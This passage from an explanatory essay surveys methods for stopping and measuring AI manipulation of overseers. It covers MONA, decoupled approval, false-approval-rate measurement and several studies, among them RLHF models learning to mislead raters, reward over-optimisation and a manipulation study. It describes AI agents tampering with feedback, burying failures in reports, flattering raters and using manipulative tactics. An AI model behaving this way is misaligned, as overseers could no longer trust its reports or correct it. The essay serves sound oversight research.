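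Ngo's argument also implies a dilemma for the overseer, who must predict later steps in some detail to train an agent that succeeds at long and difficult tasks. If her predictions are good enough to recognise an unusual plan that works, then predicting a manipulative plan may fool her as carrying it out would. Predictions too vague to fool her may not teach the agent much.

Lindner accepts that a manipulative plan could be the best one under MONA, but thinks training is much less likely to find it. He says Ngo's example starts with an AI that already plans far ahead and tries to manipulate its overseer. Training starts with a different kind of AI and makes small changes to it, each of which has to look better to the overseer than the alternative. The first step of a manipulative plan usually looks strange to her, so she rates it lower even if she doesn't know what it is for.

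Filan replied with a case in which each small change does look better. An AI makes chemicals, and one of them happens to leave the overseer slightly dazed and content. She foresees that she would approve of it after taking it, so she approves it now. The next version is a little stronger. Lindner had no argument that this couldn't happen. The two agreed that an overseer is fairly safe if she doesn't foresee that a step will lead to high ratings, or if she foresees it and understands that the ratings would come about in a bad way. She is in danger when she foresees the high ratings but not what is wrong with them. Lindner thinks this is uncommon, but Filan pointed out that it could arise whenever an AI hands part of the work to another system or organisation whose methods are hard to foresee.

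Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, has given Ngo a different answer. He argues that a small mistake in rewarding outcomes can make a disastrous plan the best one available, because the agent will search for anything that scores well. This is less likely with a small mistake in approving single actions, because the overseer would have to approve the disastrous actions. Ngo objects that an overseer who can spot a bad action could just as well give it a low reward in ordinary training.

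Ngo and Shah disagree mainly about how overseers judge actions and how capable overseers are. If people can judge an action only by working out its consequences, Ngo's point is strong, because approval then repeats the errors of a reward for outcomes. Shah thinks people often judge by habit and rules of thumb, and that an overseer with AI assistance could be more capable than the agent she trains. The clinic's manager can apply a rule such as "don't waste my time with confessions" without forecasting anything. But she is less capable than the agent when it comes to backups, the one subject that matters here.

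Ngo and Shah agree that training on one step at a time doesn't produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. To estimate what the manager will approve, the agent may have to reason about the whole plan, as she does. Christiano's remedy of rating the agent's internal steps would apply here, but the steps would become so small and numerous that a learned overseer would have to do nearly all the rating.

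### What the restriction costs

An agent trained this way can't learn a good action that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, because the people giving approval wouldn't have seen its value.

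An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the result an expert would achieve by taking over after it, an agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert. It picks the next action she rates highest, which may be one she would not have thought of. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he often recognises a good proposal that he couldn't have written. Filan added that commentators took AlphaGo's famous move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to measure how far it could surpass her.

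The MONA paper did not recommend its method for the systems of 2025, arguing that closer monitoring would usually be enough. It made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a monitor can also backfire. When Uesato and colleagues added a penalty for tampering that a trained detector had spotted, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

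### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues had more success with decoupled approval, which can remove some of the incentive to corrupt even the current rating. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

Suppose the clinic's agent can either make a slow but honest backup, which deserves a rating of 4, or edit the ratings file to raise every new rating by 4, which deserves a rating of 1.

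| Action carried out | Recorded rating if asked about the backup | Recorded rating if asked about the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest backup | 4 | 1 |
| Edit to the ratings file | 8 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent gets a rating for the action it just carried out. The backup earns 4 and the edit earns 5, so the agent learns to edit the file. With decoupled approval, the agent carries out one action and asks for a rating of another. In both rows, the backup scores three points more than the edit, so the agent learns to make the backup.

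The method works if the corruption adds the same amount whatever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update then points in the same direction as it would with honest ratings. This condition is easy to break. If the edit instead changed every rating of an edit to 9 and left the other ratings alone, the bottom row would be 4 and 9. An agent that carried out each action half the time would then receive average ratings of 4 for the backup and 5 for the edit.

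In the apple experiment, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% of episodes to 6% with one learning algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. An agent whose feedback could not be corrupted still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the tampering that remained in the better result may have been mostly accidental. The overseer was a network already trained to collect apples, and the researchers ran each method only twice. Disturbing blocks is also a much simpler way to corrupt feedback than influencing a person.

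Some manipulation meets the condition, such as praise that raises the manager's rating of every plan by a point. Agreeing with her doesn't meet it, because that raises her rating of only the plan she already favoured.

Decoupling is weakest when the action is a message. To rate a message the agent hasn't sent, the manager still has to read it, and a flattering note can affect her as she reads. An outside technician could read it instead, but a misleading account of the drive could fool the technician too.

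## Measuring manipulation by checking ratings against the truth

A developer can't tell from the agent's ratings alone whether decoupled approval, a standard form or an outside rater worked, because better work and better manipulation both raise ratings. The developer also needs independent ground truth, a measure of quality that depends on neither the agent nor the rater's impression, such as an outside technician's trial restore of a backup.

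### Ratings and results side by side

The basic design compares ratings with ground truth twice, before and after the agent trains on ratings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent makes 200 backups each time and writes a report on each one. The manager reads each report and approves or rejects the backup, and then the technician tries to restore it.

| | Before training | After training |
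|---|---|---|
| Working backups she approves | 80 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Failed backups she approves (false approval rate) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All backups she approves | 110 of 200 (55%) | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |
| Backups she misjudges | 50 of 200 (25%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) |

Her approval rate rises by 17.5 points, although the backups are no better. Of the 35 extra approvals, 30 go to failed backups, which accounts for 15 of the 17.5 points and doubles her false approval rate.

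If accuracy has not changed, the overall approval and error rates are enough to work out how many of the extra approvals went to bad outputs:

points from bad outputs = (rise in approval rate + rise in error rate) ÷ 2.

Each extra approval of a bad output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while each extra approval of a good output raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate by the same amount, so those two changes cancel in the sum. For the clinic, the formula gives (17.5 + 12.5) ÷ 2 = 15.

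A higher false approval rate doesn't always mean more harm. If training had also raised the share of working backups to 90%, only 20 would have failed, and the manager would have approved 12 failed backups instead of 30. The clinic would be safer, even though she was more likely to approve any given failed backup.

The measurement also needs enough failures. With 100 failed backups each time, the 30-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points. An agent that fails 2% of the time produces only about four failures in 200 backups, so the developer would have to check many more backups or include extra failures and adjust the overall rates afterwards.

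### Human raters before and after RLHF

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues made this comparison with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that were small even by the standards of 2024, when the paper appeared. They chose two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

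Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading comprehension answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model produced an output before or after training.

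These people did not supply the training reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

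| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate | Rise due to wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | About 8 points |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | About 11 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | About 14 points |

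The last column applies the formula above and assumes that correctness did not change. Wen and colleagues report that it barely rose. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by more than total approvals did, so raters must also have approved fewer correct answers. The raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training. Raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters didn't cause the rise either, since the error rate went up for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward.

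The raters' comments suggest what training changed. Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. For example, it would start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for its wrong answers, with subtler errors of logic and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after training passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before training had passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it often failed the first test a rater tried.

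As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the flawed rewards. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the increase.

Inspecting the model's internal activity could not replace checking its programs against known correct answers. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that used this kind of activity and was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it on a secret cue, but it did little better than chance on their own model's wrong programs.

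### A dispute over the reading task

The reading results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

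A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly, so becoming more persuasive is almost its only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the choice of model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

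*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say they deliberately limited the information to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that shortening text is common in training software. The comparison with hurried raters is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentioned either restriction.

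The critique has gaps too. It reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters, who would have been needed to show whether a more accurate model had still become more convincing on the questions it got wrong. Its objection to the programming result is also weaker, because most of the problem descriptions were complete, although about a third were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training on a flawed reward can raise false approvals. The reading result shows what training selects when the truth is unavailable, and probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary RLHF.

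Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the incentive is strong when the feedback comes from paid raters instead of ordinary users.

In a later study, Liang and colleagues trained the shopping assistants that learned to mislead customers with true statements. They report that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of empty or misleading talk they measured also became more common. On political questions the increases were smaller, ranging from about 4% for misleading true statements to 9.8% for evasive wording. These figures show that satisfaction can rise along with misleading language, but they don't measure how many false claims a human rater would have approved.

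### When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

Wen and colleagues compared two points in time, but quality can rise and then fall between them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked quality throughout the process. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using up to 90,000 comparisons, and then optimized a language model to score well on one of the imitations.

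One way to do this is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. At first the gold score rose along with the imitation's score. Later it fell while the imitation's score went on rising, an effect called over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The α term captures the real improvement and the β term the growing loss from exploiting the imitation's mistakes. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. It would be back at zero when d reached 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to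 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

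A developer with ground truth can check true performance at intervals during training and stop near its peak. Without ground truth, the developer sees only a score that keeps improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but found no explicit law for its effect, so a developer can't use their formula to work out how much data would make a given amount of training safe.

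No people took part in this experiment, and an answer that exploits a small reward model may look absurd to a human. Wen and colleagues make the same point about earlier work on flawed rewards, arguing that people can reject such answers once they recognise them. Over-optimisation becomes manipulation of the overseer only when the tricks that work on the reward model also work on her. Measuring her false approval rate tests whether they do.

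### Luck, harder failures and manipulation

Even a rise in human false approvals doesn't prove manipulation. Ratings contain luck, and anyone who selects outputs by rating also selects lucky ones. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which a score is true quality plus unrelated noise and both follow a bell curve:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance).

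If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The top-rated outputs will therefore be worse on average than their ratings suggest, even if the agent did nothing to the raters. But quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality like the one Gao and colleagues saw. A developer can also show the same outputs to new raters, who won't repeat the first group's random errors but will share its common weaknesses.

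The same figures can also appear when the remaining failures are harder to spot. Suppose that 60 of the clinic's 100 failed backups are obvious, of which the manager approves 10%, and 40 are subtle, of which she approves 60%. She approves 30 in all, so her false approval rate is 30%. If the agent then learns to prevent every obvious failure, she still approves 24 of the 40 that remain, and her false approval rate doubles to 60% even though the agent has only become better at its job.

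Wen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the questions equally hard, but the mistakes may still differ. A program with one obscure bug is harder to judge than one that doesn't run, even when both try to solve the same problem.

A developer can isolate one manipulation route by changing only that route and keeping the content fixed. Suppose the technician takes the reports on the 100 failed backups from after training and moves each mention of the failure to the first line. New raters who resemble the manager approve 35 of the edited reports, compared with 60 of the originals, so burying the failure added 25 approvals. The technician should edit the reports from before training in the same way. If that lowers approvals from 30 to 25, burying the failure already added 5 approvals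 before training, and training increased that effect by 20. Cheng and colleagues similarly varied the warmth of an AI's reply separately from whether it took the user's side.

Such an experiment works best for routes that don't change the facts, such as framing, flattery and the order of a report. For selective disclosure, the technician has to add the missing facts, and raters may respond to the extra length as well as to the facts themselves. Testing each route separately would also miss effects that depend on a combination, such as a compliment that matters only when the manager is already tired.

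Giving some raters more time would test how much of the increase in wrong approvals is due to haste. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. If raters with half an hour approved no more wrong answers after the AI's training than before it, the training mainly taught the AI to exploit haste. If they still approved many more, the AI's arguments mislead even careful readers. Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, but they suggest studying how the results change with more or less capable raters.

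### When nobody has the answer key

A trial restore shows clearly whether a backup works, but much of an assistant's work has no such test. Sometimes the developer can create a partial answer key, as Smyth and colleagues did by planting defects in the files that agents had to review. This method doesn't measure how agents handle other kinds of fault. Some advice can also be checked in part. Nobody can prove which storage supplier suits the clinic's priorities, but a technician can check the price, the contract terms and the time a restore takes.

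The results of some decisions only become known much later. Keeping the backup drive in the server cupboard will look sound in any year without a fire, so one outcome proves little. To test the ratings on such decisions, the developer can give the agent and the raters records as they stood two years ago, then compare the ratings with what happened next. The agent's training data must not include those outcomes. If the developer uses only cases that have already been resolved, the test will also favour quick results over slow ones. The developer uses the outcomes only to check the ratings, not to reward the agent, which avoids the problem with training on hindsight.

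A panel of experts can replace an answer key if its members have the time, skill and information that ordinary raters lack. They should examine the backup, not just the agent's report on it, and record a verdict before they read the agent's argument, because the argument may mislead them too. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who reads through a few outputs is just another human rater and may form the same false impression. If the panel members often disagree, their verdict is too uncertain to reveal small changes in the false approval rate.

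An AI judge costs less than a panel, but it is independent only if it isn't fooled by the same things as the raters. The next table compares three judges on the clinic's 200 backups. The technician is always right. Both AI judges recognise every working backup, but before training each wrongly passes 20 failed ones. One makes its mistakes at random and still passes 20 failed backups after training. The other is fooled only by reports that also fool the manager, and it passes 50 failed backups after training.

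| Source of the "truth" | Working backups, before → after | Manager's false approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 50% → 50% | 30% → 60% |
| AI judge with random mistakes | 60% → 60% | 30% → 60% |
| AI judge with the manager's weaknesses | 60% → 75% | 12.5% → 20% |

The judge with random mistakes overstates the number of working backups but still measures the false approval rates correctly. The judge that shares the manager's weaknesses shows a large improvement in the backups and misses most of the rise in false approvals, because it counts each report that fools both it and the manager as a success. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that training had gone well.

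Researchers often use AI verdicts as the truth anyway. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. It measured quality as how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over a human-written one. If GPT-4's verdicts favor the same superficial features that the training rewarded, the real fall in quality may be larger than the curve shows.

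Better information can make a judge more independent. *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, gave AI judges wrong answers that had previously passed as correct. The judges caught more of them when given more reference material. In the clinic, a judge with the restore log would probably be much more useful than a larger judge with only the agent's report. A developer can check a judge's independence by having the technician test some of the backups that both the judge and the manager approved.

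### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured manipulation without a set of correct answers. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim to move them towards one option. For one group, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, while for another it was given only the aim and told not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one option instead of talking to an AI.

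The researchers measured how often the model used any of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. They separately measured how far people changed their beliefs and actions. The actions included giving up part of a bonus payment. The table compares each AI version with the cards using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, the 3.44 for investments means that among people whose first choice opposed the model's aim, 65% of those in the AI group switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read cards.

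| Outcome | AI told to use tactics | AI given only the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Investments: switched sides | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Supplements: switched sides | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Policy: gave money | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Investments: staked the bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the aim. A developer who counted tactics would have judged the first version more than three times as manipulative, but the two versions did not differ reliably in how many people switched sides on policy or investments. Talking to the AI clearly affected what people did with their money only for investments.

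People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These links may not be causal, because the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

The counts came from an AI judge. It classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly but only 57.3% of a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed with ordinary people slightly less often than expected by chance. Since people agreed so little, a modest difference between two models' rates of manipulation could reflect how the judge classified borderline cases.

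People's own ratings were no better at revealing the manipulation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the model that used tactics 4.24 for helpfulness in policy conversations and the other version 4.25. In investment conversations, the scores were 4.06 and 3.90. Training an agent on such scores would do little to discourage the tactics and, for investments, might slightly encourage them.

Unlike the comparison with an answer key, this experiment measures which tactics a model uses and whether people change their minds, but not whether they move away from the truth. Akbulut and colleagues call the second measure persuasive efficacy because honest arguments can change people's minds too. The model was also told to influence people and had not learned to do so from their approval. A researcher could combine the two designs by training a model on users' ratings and then having it advise people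 on choices where one option is worse on the known facts, such as two funds that differ only in their fees. Counting how many people approve the more expensive fund before and after the model is trained would give a false approval rate alongside the tactics and the change in belief.
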